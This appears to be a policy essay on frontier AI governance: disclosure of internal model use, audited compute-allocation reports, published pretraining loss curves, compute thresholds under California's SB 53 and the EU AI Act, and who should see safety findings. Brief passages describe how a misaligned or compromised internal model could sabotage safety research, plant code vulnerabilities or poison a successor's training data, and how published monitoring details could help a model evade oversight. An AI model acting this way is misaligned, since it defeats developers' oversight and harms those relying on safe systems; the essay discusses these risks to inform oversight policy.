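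Two existing duties apply to internal use. California's confidential quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and signatories to the EU's code must describe in each model report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But neither duty specifies what a company should disclose about that use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors. A report tied to a release can also miss work that didn't contribute to the released model, such as continuing research or the testing of other models. Internal systems change all the time as staff retrain them and connect them to new tools, so there may be no obvious time to report on them.

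### Why automated research widens the gap

AI companies now use their own models for much more than routine tasks such as summarising meetings, so they have more to disclose. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. OpenAI's researchers have used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic reported that its staff's productivity rose fourfold on average with Mythos Preview.

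A model with this kind of access could do damage even if it were never released to customers. If it had the wrong goals, or an attacker had compromised it, it could distort safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the data used to train its successor. The company might then release the successor with a flaw that its system card doesn't mention, because nobody there knows about it.

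Automation may also speed up research so much that regulators can't keep up. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI could advance faster than governments review their safety standards, and that human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will produce runaway acceleration or stall. The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the question, and they have reasons to keep it private. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

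### Four categories of information

The list that Charnock and co-authors proposed in April 2026 covers models that carry out "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes a developer's research, development or core infrastructure. This includes a publicly sold model if the company also uses it to write training code, but not an unreleased model that only drafts press releases.

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
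|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal inference (running trained models) that goes to models doing privileged tasks; large differences in ability from public models |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering, from seconds to days; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
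| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how well humans can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it would respond; how often it reviews its practices; roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are |

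Disclosing the capabilities of internal models would show outsiders how fast a company is progressing before it releases anything. Outsiders who know that an internal model is a fine-tuned version of a public one can also infer something about its safety training. But rivals could learn from the same disclosures that a new training run has begun, and seeing a company shift computing power towards internal research could push them to do the same. Charnock and co-authors would therefore let a company inform auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, with compute figures given as broad summaries. Benchmarks cost money to run, and the best models score close to the maximum on some of them, so readers may soon learn little from a high score.

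Knowing how a company uses its models internally helps outsiders judge how much damage an accident could do. An agent that runs for two days and whose changes enter the training pipeline without anyone reading them can do more harm than one that asks for approval every few minutes. Disclosing this information can also reveal the company's working methods or embarrass it. The company could mention "coding and synthetic training data" in a public report and give the details only to a trusted evaluator. This would protect its methods better than its reputation, since a regulator may still dislike what it reads.

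Safety mitigations are the hardest category to publish, because a description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and co-authors separate training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe in public, from the specific systems that catch violations. Companies would share details of those systems with outside experts over secure channels, and the experts could then look for weaknesses. For example, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities.

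Governance information shows whether a company has planned for problems. For instance, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying it widely among its staff. A list of people with access also helps outsiders judge how much power a few insiders hold. One danger is that a company will avoid examining its practices if it has to publish what it finds. Another is that it will cite a rival's weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough. Confidential reviews would reduce the first danger but do little about the second, which needs a standard that doesn't depend on what competitors do.

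For a company that won't answer everything, Charnock and co-authors pick four items that they think offer a large benefit at little cost:

- the behaviours it monitors for, and its planned responses
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- the safeguards in place
- the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews

They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If little had changed, the report could mostly reaffirm the last one. But companies would have to decide for themselves what counts as significant, and outsiders without access to the models would struggle to check any of the answers. The share of reviewed changes seems the most useful of the four, because a later auditor could compare it with the company's records.

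### Following the computing power

A company could also report how it uses its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose "verified compute allocation disclosures", which would show how much of that power goes into making the company's models more capable. They want this partly so that a company that promises to slow down can prove it has done so.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips and measures it in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The log also records who started the job, when, and on which type of chip. For research jobs, it includes the code, the datasets, and links to any AI agent that launched the job and any further jobs it launched. For work done for customers or staff, it includes the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the results are used in training.

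The company then adds up the hours in a common unit, because chips differ in power. If a new chip did the work of three older ones, 1,000 hours on it would count as 3,000. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training, and internal use of models for any of these. The company also estimates how much of its hardware is idle.

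Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented splits, one for a company developing at full speed and one for a company that has deliberately slowed down.

| Use of computing power | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results fed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
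| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work takes 66% of the total in the first case and 20% in the second, once the customer work that feeds into training is included.

A third-party auditor checks the figures, and the company publishes them, perhaps every two weeks. The company must also publish its method, its estimated error, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power in that class were going to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would fall to about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise from the company's description that the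 project was mislabelled.

Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in a company's SB 53 safety framework at first, then moving it to financial filings or a dedicated regulation, where a false figure would carry heavier liability. They expect a chief executive who might be liable to check the numbers more carefully.

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even for such a company. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, the error is larger than the share the full-speed company uses for safety and other non-capabilities research combined. Such a disclosure could reliably distinguish 66% from 20%, but it couldn't show whether safety research had grown from 4% to 6%. In a blog version posted the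 next day, Larsen and Dean added that they weren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

Anthropic voluntarily published figures of this kind in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Other companies could follow this example, but only regular figures would show a trend.

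### Reports to government

DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (26 October 2026) reported on a new framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The framework would require major developers to disclose whether they use their own AI to develop new models, and how extensively, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). The aim is to give federal officials a better view of this cycle, which may be accelerating. The proposal came out while a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

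The group's August blueprint had explained how such reporting could work. The requirement would cover a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The company would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. American public companies already report to investors on a similar schedule.

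ARI wants the filings to be based on numbers an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each area of research. A company could add its own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time its AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. The company would also report what share of the AI's work humans examine. If agents made 10,000 changes to its research code in a quarter and staff examined 500 of them, it would report 5%.

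A high review rate can be misleading if reviewers have no time to think, as would be the case for an engineer who approved 400 changes an hour. ARI would therefore also ask whether people can step in before the AI's work enters the research process, whether the volume and speed of that work leave time to assess it, whether supervisors have enough information to check that the system is safe, and whether humans keep real control over its decisions.

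The public would see summaries of only the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus government reports that combine information from all the companies. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not merely for making a truthful disclosure. Without that protection, a company that honestly reported that humans review only 5% of changes might regret having measured the share.

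The proposals differ in how often companies would report. ARI's quarterly schedule matches California's current one, but officials should learn of sudden changes sooner under ARI's four-day rule. California's SB 27 would require monthly reports if it passes. Officials could then learn in early February about a change made in January, whereas a quarterly report might not reach them until April.

### The published loss curves

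In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss, a measure of progress they had previously kept private. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 on 22 November. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve on 4 December.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI uses a form called log-perplexity:

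log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it assigned to the actual second token, and so on through all n tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are per-token averages using natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the mathematical model about 47%.

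Outsiders quickly found from the curve that loss had begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years or more at the old one. These estimates are rough because the second line is based on so few models, but a government could use them to decide how soon it needs to be ready.

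The curve also includes a model that OpenAI described only as internal, so the public learned something about a system it couldn't use. The measure also reflects improvements that a count of training operations would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter called Tenobrus, who considers loss a much better measure than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

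Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because OpenAI tested its models on its own code. Anthropic also used its own code, so readers can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not the loss values themselves. The curves also don't show whether loss fell because of more computing power, better algorithms or better data, and each cause would suggest a different forecast.

The largest omission from pretraining loss is reinforcement learning, which teaches a pretrained model to do things like solve science problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, which would suggest that it is the more capable model,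 but it scores 137 to o3's 149.

These gaps matter more if companies use loss to set limits. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that a company could shift its loss figure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A limit on loss might also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Even a perfect loss curve would fit only in the capabilities row of Charnock and co-authors' table, and would not show what the company lets a model do or who monitors it.

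### Secrets, rivals and relabelled work

Companies have commercial secrets to protect. If capabilities research jumped from 40% to 64% of a company's computing power in a fortnight, a competitor might guess that a large training run had started and plan its own release around it. Averaging the figures over a quarter, or publishing them late, would mostly prevent this. Both would also delay the warning to everyone else, which is a reason to give regulators the figures promptly even if the public gets them later.

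The objection that disclosure could help rivals is more serious, because it concerns safety as well as profit. If a disclosure helps other developers catch up, it may speed up the race it was meant to make visible. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the curve "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

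The two decisions are compatible, because the number of steps a company has taken is less useful to a rival than a description of how it took them. A loss curve shows that large improvements are possible, which may encourage a competitor to look for them, but it doesn't show how to achieve them. The share of changes that humans review doesn't show this either. The objection is much stronger against disclosing details of training methods, but none of these proposals would require those details in a public report.

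Companies could also appear to comply by relabelling their work. A team that improves a model's reasoning could call the project safety research because better reasoning also makes the model easier to monitor. Dean and Larsen's strict definition would count that project as capabilities work, but someone still has to notice the mislabelling, and they concede that the boundary has many hard cases. A company could also run experiments on computers outside the logging system. Dean and Larsen warn that neither kind of error requires deliberate fraud. A manager who knows that the company wants a low capabilities figure may decide every doubtful case in the way that lowers it. They want companies to state in each report that they haven't done either, so that anyone who later finds a hidden cluster or a mislabelled project can point to a specific false statement.

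## Which test should decide who is in the higher tier?

Legislators want the extra duties to fall on developers whose models could do exceptional harm. Nobody can measure that danger before a model exists, so a law has to use a substitute that is easier to measure. Current laws and bills use five tests, often in combination.

| Test | What it stands in for | When the company knows the answer | Who can check it |
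|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The model's capability | Roughly, before training starts | The developer and its cloud provider; others can only estimate |
| Measured capability | The danger itself, or something close to it | After at least some training | Anyone with good tests and enough access |
| Number of users | How many people a failure could reach | After release | Mainly the developer |
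| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After the year ends | Accountants and tax authorities |
| Research spending | The scale of the effort to build advanced models | From its budget, then from its accounts | Accountants, if the law defines research clearly |

### Compute and capability

A developer has to plan its computing months ahead, so a compute test shows early whether it belongs in the higher tier. The test is also fairly hard to game, because a company that trains with less compute to avoid the law will usually end up with a weaker model. Arnold and Bernardo argue in comments published by LawAI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that compute still tracks capability well. Models now do better when they spend more computing time on each answer, but when that time is equal, the model with more training tends to perform better.

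A compute test wrongly includes models that took a lot of compute to train but perform poorly. It misses models that are as capable as those above the threshold but took less compute to train, and some specialised models, such as a small one that is very good at designing proteins.

Outsiders also struggle to check the figure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets California's threshold of 10^26 operations and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). These claims are too far apart for both to be right, even allowing for the time between them.

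Measured capability is closer to what legislators care about. The law could set a minimum score on an index such as the one in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which Anthropic adapted for its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that can compare pupils who sat different exams. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale, so a model can get a score without being run on every benchmark.

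But a company can't score a model it hasn't trained, so it wouldn't know in advance whether the law would apply. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

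A general score can miss a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at virology, and it can overrate one that was trained on the test answers. A company that wants a low score can also get one easily by making little effort, as in the invented biology test. Someone independent would have to check the testing before anyone could rely on the result.

Arnold and Bernardo would therefore combine the two tests, using compute as a first filter and capability evaluations to correct its errors. EU law works somewhat like this. A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold as higher-tier.

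### Users, revenue and research spending

Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with a product's reach, such as a faulty chatbot giving millions of people bad medical advice. It is a poor guide to the severe risks that most frontier laws target. A homework app with 50 million users may run on a modest model, while a dangerous internal model may have only a few hundred users, all employees. If people can download a model, nobody knows how many are using it. A company could also sell through resellers and report them as a handful of business customers.

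A revenue test identifies the developers that can afford to comply. California's legislators added one to the bill that became SB 53. According to the California State Assembly, the threshold was originally $100 million and was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it in response to opposition, and the final law uses $500 million.

The previous year's revenue is easy to verify but always out of date. A start-up that earns $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 stays in California's lower tier until January 2028. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing may never leave that tier. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the higher tier by moving its model into a small subsidiary. But it could still license the model to an independent partner that keeps most of the customers' payments.

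A test based on research spending would cover a laboratory with no sales. California's SB 27 uses this test to decide which companies would face limits on AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill's strictest rules would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. AB 1, the bill to amend SB 53, combines the same compute figure with $100 million in research spending.

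The largest developers would easily pass such a test. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total isn't limited to research, but if even a tenth of it went to research, two such quarters would bring research spending above $1 billion.

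Near the threshold, a company's tier depends on accounting. A company could stay below it by classifying its engineers as product staff or getting cheap computing from an investor. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, partly addressed the second tactic by valuing a model's training at the average market price of cloud computing, whatever the developer had actually paid. But no accounting rule can fix the test's other errors. A company can spend $1 billion on a disappointing model while a more skilful rival builds a better one for $100 million.

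### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure into American policy in October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Both numbers were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly. No model then on the market was publicly known to have reached 10^26, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

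By then California had used the same number in a bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, along with versions fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 more operations, according to the California State Assembly. In one version, a new state body would have set the compute figure from 2027. The cost condition would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. If the price per operation halved, a 10^26 model that had cost $120 million to train would cost $60 million and no longer be covered.

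California's SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, dropped the training-cost test, and placed the heavier duties on developers with high revenue. New York and Illinois then copied the compute threshold. All three states therefore still define frontier models by a number chosen in 2023 as a stopgap, for models that did not yet exist.

### What Anthropic's statement means under SB 53

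On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the LessWrong forum, quotes Kaplan as adding that in many cases the models "used considerably less". It also reports a later clarification on X that the count includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

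SB 53 doesn't treat a model below the threshold as a frontier model. For such a model, Anthropic does not have to:

- publish a transparency report when it releases the model
- apply its safety framework to the model
- include the model in its confidential summaries of risk from internal use
- report a critical safety incident involving the model, though the law encourages it to

Anthropic can do all of this voluntarily, and it may have bound itself to do some of it. If Anthropic promises in its framework to run certain tests on smaller models too, the attorney general could argue that skipping them breaches the company's duty to follow the framework. Anthropic could reply that the statute requires a framework only for frontier models.

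The company's own status depends on whether it has trained, or started to train, at least one model intended to pass 10^26. An unreleased model counts, and the law has no procedure for leaving the category later. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that some of the year's models did pass the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having passed it. If any Claude model has, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million. It must then publish a framework and send the state summaries of risk from its frontier models, even though most of its recent products aren't frontier models. If no Claude model had passed the threshold and none in training was meant to, SB 53 would not apply to Anthropic.

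Because later training counts, a model can also enter the category after release. If a developer sells a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train and then applies another 4 × 10^25 to it, only the new version needs a transparency report. A developer that keeps improving one base model therefore has to keep a running total of operations.

### How quickly the number goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. The Reason Foundation's figure is much lower, a doubling every 16 months. The table shows how many training operations a developer would need, at each rate, to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

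| Years from now | Sixfold gain each year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 model while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. At the slower rate, it would take nearly four and a half years. The three-year figure in the faster column is slightly less than the compute used to train the small company's 8-billion-parameter model in the opening example. That forecast seems doubtful, since an average across many models may not hold for such a small one, or for three more years. But even at the slower rate, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would be well out of date by the end of the decade.

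How the compute threshold should change over time depends on which models legislators want to cover. If they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold must fall as algorithms improve. If they want to cover only the most advanced models of the day, it must rise if the largest training runs keep growing. SB 53 reflects both aims. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend a definition that fits models "at the frontier", but the California Legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks.

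In objecting to a threshold of 10^25 operations, Sacks assumes that the law is meant to cover only the leading developers. He wrote in October 2026 that the federal bill Anthropic had drafted, which used that figure, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). More companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper. But at Ho and colleagues' rate, a start-up that uses 10^25 operations two years from now will get a model that would take 3.6 × 10^26 operations today. California already requires developers to report on models of that size.

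By then, the start-up's model would no longer give any early warning, and security teams would have had two years to prepare. That could justify lighter duties for the start-up, but its model could still cause harm.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

A threshold that counted only pretraining would miss what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) shows that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, although their pretraining loss was almost the same. Such a threshold would treat the three models as nearly identical.

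SB 53 avoids that mistake by counting reinforcement learning, but it gives every operation the same weight. If an operation adds more capability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, a company can build a stronger model below the threshold by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning. The law also doesn't specify what belongs in the count. During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, which can take a lot of computing. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include those attempts, but a company near the threshold would have a reason to read it narrowly.

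Distillation creates a larger gap. In distillation, a developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce answers and reasoning, then trains a smaller student model on them. If training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and training the student took 3 × 10^24, the student may still have much of the teacher's ability in the areas covered by its training data. SB 53 counts the operations used to train "a preceding foundation model" that the developer modifies, but the student is a separate model, so the teacher's operations probably don't count towards its total.

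A large developer could therefore keep its strongest model for internal use and sell only distilled students. It would have to publish a framework and send California confidential summaries about the teacher. But it would never have to publish a transparency report, since it hasn't released the teacher and the students are too small. A rival that trained a student on the teacher's answers, with or without permission, might have no duties under SB 53.

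Arnold and Bernardo would treat distilled models differently depending on the duty. If a rule mainly creates paperwork, a company could file once for a group of similar models. If a rule is meant to prevent a particular danger, it may have to cover distilled versions too, because companies could otherwise avoid it easily.

### Classify the model or the company?

All these problems arise because the law classifies models one at a time. It could instead classify companies and apply the duties to everything they build. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Their rules would apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

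Supporters of a company test argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, especially for models that reason at length before answering. They also think that much of the risk depends on the company's overall conduct, including how it secures its systems and what it lets its internal models do. Under a company test, nobody would have to decide whether each new version, internal experiment or model trained on another model's outputs counts as a frontier model. The test would also exempt nearly all start-ups.

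Arnold and Bernardo had argued the opposite earlier that year, saying that the special challenges of foundation models come from the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)". They agreed with the draft of Bommasani and colleagues' report that, for now, compute combined with other measures was better than a test of the developer. Their argument still counts against the Carnegie proposal. A small company that distils or steals a powerful model can be dangerous while spending far less than $1 billion. And a company that spends that much may also sell translation tools that don't need a report on biological weapons.

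The better choice seems to depend on the duty. Security, internal use, whistleblowing and how managers decide on a release concern the whole company and don't change when one model crosses a threshold, while test results belong to a particular model. One law can use different definitions for different duties, as Arnold and Bernardo recommend, and SB 53 already does so to some extent. Its whistleblower rules cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, while its transparency reports cover only frontier models.

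A company test would do the most to close the gap that distillation leaves. Once a company qualified, the law would cover both its internal teacher model and its public student models, so the company would gain nothing by moving work from one to the other. But a test based on spending would miss small companies with dangerous models, so the law would still need another way to cover them.

### Five invented developers

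Each of these developers offers the public a text-generating model in both California and the EU.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue and a public model at 3 × 10^26 operations | Frontier developer, but not a large one: seven-item report and incident reports | Systemic-risk model: baseline and additional duties | Training data summary |
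| Retailer with $30 billion in revenue, whose largest model took 5 × 10^23 | Not covered | Baseline duties | Training data summary |
| Efficient laboratory with $2 billion in revenue, whose best model took 6 × 10^25 and rivals the leaders' | Not covered | Systemic-risk model: baseline and additional duties | Training data summary |
| Market leader with $20 billion in revenue, an internal model at 4 × 10^26, and a public student model at 8 × 10^24 | Large frontier developer: framework and confidential summaries, but no transparency report | Baseline duties for the student; the internal model may be outside the Act | Training data summary for the student |
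| Fine-tuner with $10 million in revenue, which adds 10^24 to another company's open model of 2 × 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Not treated as a provider, because it used far less than a third of the original's compute | Training data summary, if the change is material |

California requires more from the start-up than from the efficient laboratory, even though the laboratory has fifty times the revenue and may have an equally capable model. Legislators intended the opposite when they added the revenue test. The EU puts both in the top tier, but its threshold doesn't depend on what a company can afford, so the start-up must meet every duty on $40 million a year.

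Under SB 53, the fine-tuner's model may well count as a frontier model, because the total computing power includes the original training run. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The fine-tuner used one two-hundredth of the original amount, so it would not qualify, and it would have no duty under the law to tell anyone if it removed the model's safeguards.

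Errors like these would matter less if the baseline duties for all AI companies were stricter, because a company that the threshold missed would still have some safety duties. In November 2026, a state review recommended that California set safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

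### Who should change the threshold?

California's yearly review of its definitions, first due on 1 January 2027, has no end date, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, to prefer simple definitions, and to align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. Congress may make that work irrelevant. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

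The Department can only recommend a new threshold, so changing it requires a new law. If the Legislature acted on the first report as quickly as it passed SB 53, the governor would sign a bill in September 2027 and it would take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when the Department chose it would by then be six times too high to cover the same capabilities. The EU can move faster, because the Commission may change its own threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

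Companies worry about giving an agency the power to change the test because they have to plan ahead, and legislators fear that the agency will extend the law to ordinary chatbots. The agency may also lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo suggest reviewing the test on a regular timetable, with public comment and advance notice, so that companies can plan. The agency would need enough staff and outside advice to act between reviews if something important changed. To address the legislators' concern, the law could state its purpose and require that any future test cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one area or that substantially increase a named risk.

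An automatic formula would avoid the delay and the discretion, but it would need a reliable estimate of progress. After two years, the sixfold annual rate and the 16-month doubling give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 13. A formula based on the largest recent training runs would keep pace with the leading developers without that estimate, but the state would have to know how large those runs were, which developers don't have to disclose. Developers could confidentially report a figure for each new model with almost no effort, and whoever sets the next threshold would then have better information than outsiders' guesses.

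Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as the threshold. That is a good reason to let the agency add a capability or spending test. If it can only adjust the number of operations, it will have no good way to cover a distilled model that took 3 × 10^24 operations, because a threshold low enough to include that model would also include many harmless ones.

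## Who should see what: the public, regulators or vetted experts?

A disclosure rule determines how much a company must reveal and how many people can read it. Existing laws combine the two in different ways.

| Disclosure | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report from a large frontier developer | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Anyone |
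| California internal-use report | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services who need to know |
| EU documents for downstream firms | The model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical formats | Firms that build on the model |
| EU model report, under the code of practice | Full test results, sample outputs and the case for release | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
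| Illinois audit | Unredacted documents and whatever else the auditor reasonably needs | The auditor; the state and the public get a redacted report |

### What each audience can do

Suppose a company's testers find a prompt that, in 30% of attempts, gets its newest model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. Other developers need the prompt so they can try it on their own models and retrain any that fail, which nobody else can do for them. They don't need to know which company found it.

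A downstream firm that sells a chemistry tutor built on the model can add a filter or switch off a feature the same day. It needs to know which kinds of question are affected and how often the attack works. A regulator can demand answers, compare them with what other companies have reported in confidence, and impose penalties, but it may not have the specialists to judge whether the 30% figure is sound. Vetted researchers and evaluators can repeat the test and check whether the company's fix works, but they can't order the company to do anything.

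Customers can leave the company, and journalists and voters can put pressure on it, or on a regulator that does nothing, even though members of the public can't fix the model or inspect it closely. A public statement also lets anyone with contrary evidence come forward, including people the company and the regulator have never heard of.

### Helping attackers

A criminal can use a jailbreak as soon as someone publishes it, while the company may need weeks to retrain its model. Some test questions are also risky to publish, because a question about a laboratory procedure can reveal part of it.

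But secrecy protects less than it seems to, because anyone can look for jailbreaks in a public chatbot, and a criminal who finds one won't report it. Keeping a jailbreak secret also leaves other developers exposed to it. And much of what regulators and customers need to know is harmless. For example, no one could learn how to carry out the attack from the 30% figure.

Delaying publication resolves much of the conflict between openness and security. The company could tell the regulator and other developers about a flaw at once, and tell the public after it is fixed. Software security researchers already work this way, often giving a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If there is no fix, the company can publish how serious the flaw is but withhold how to exploit it.

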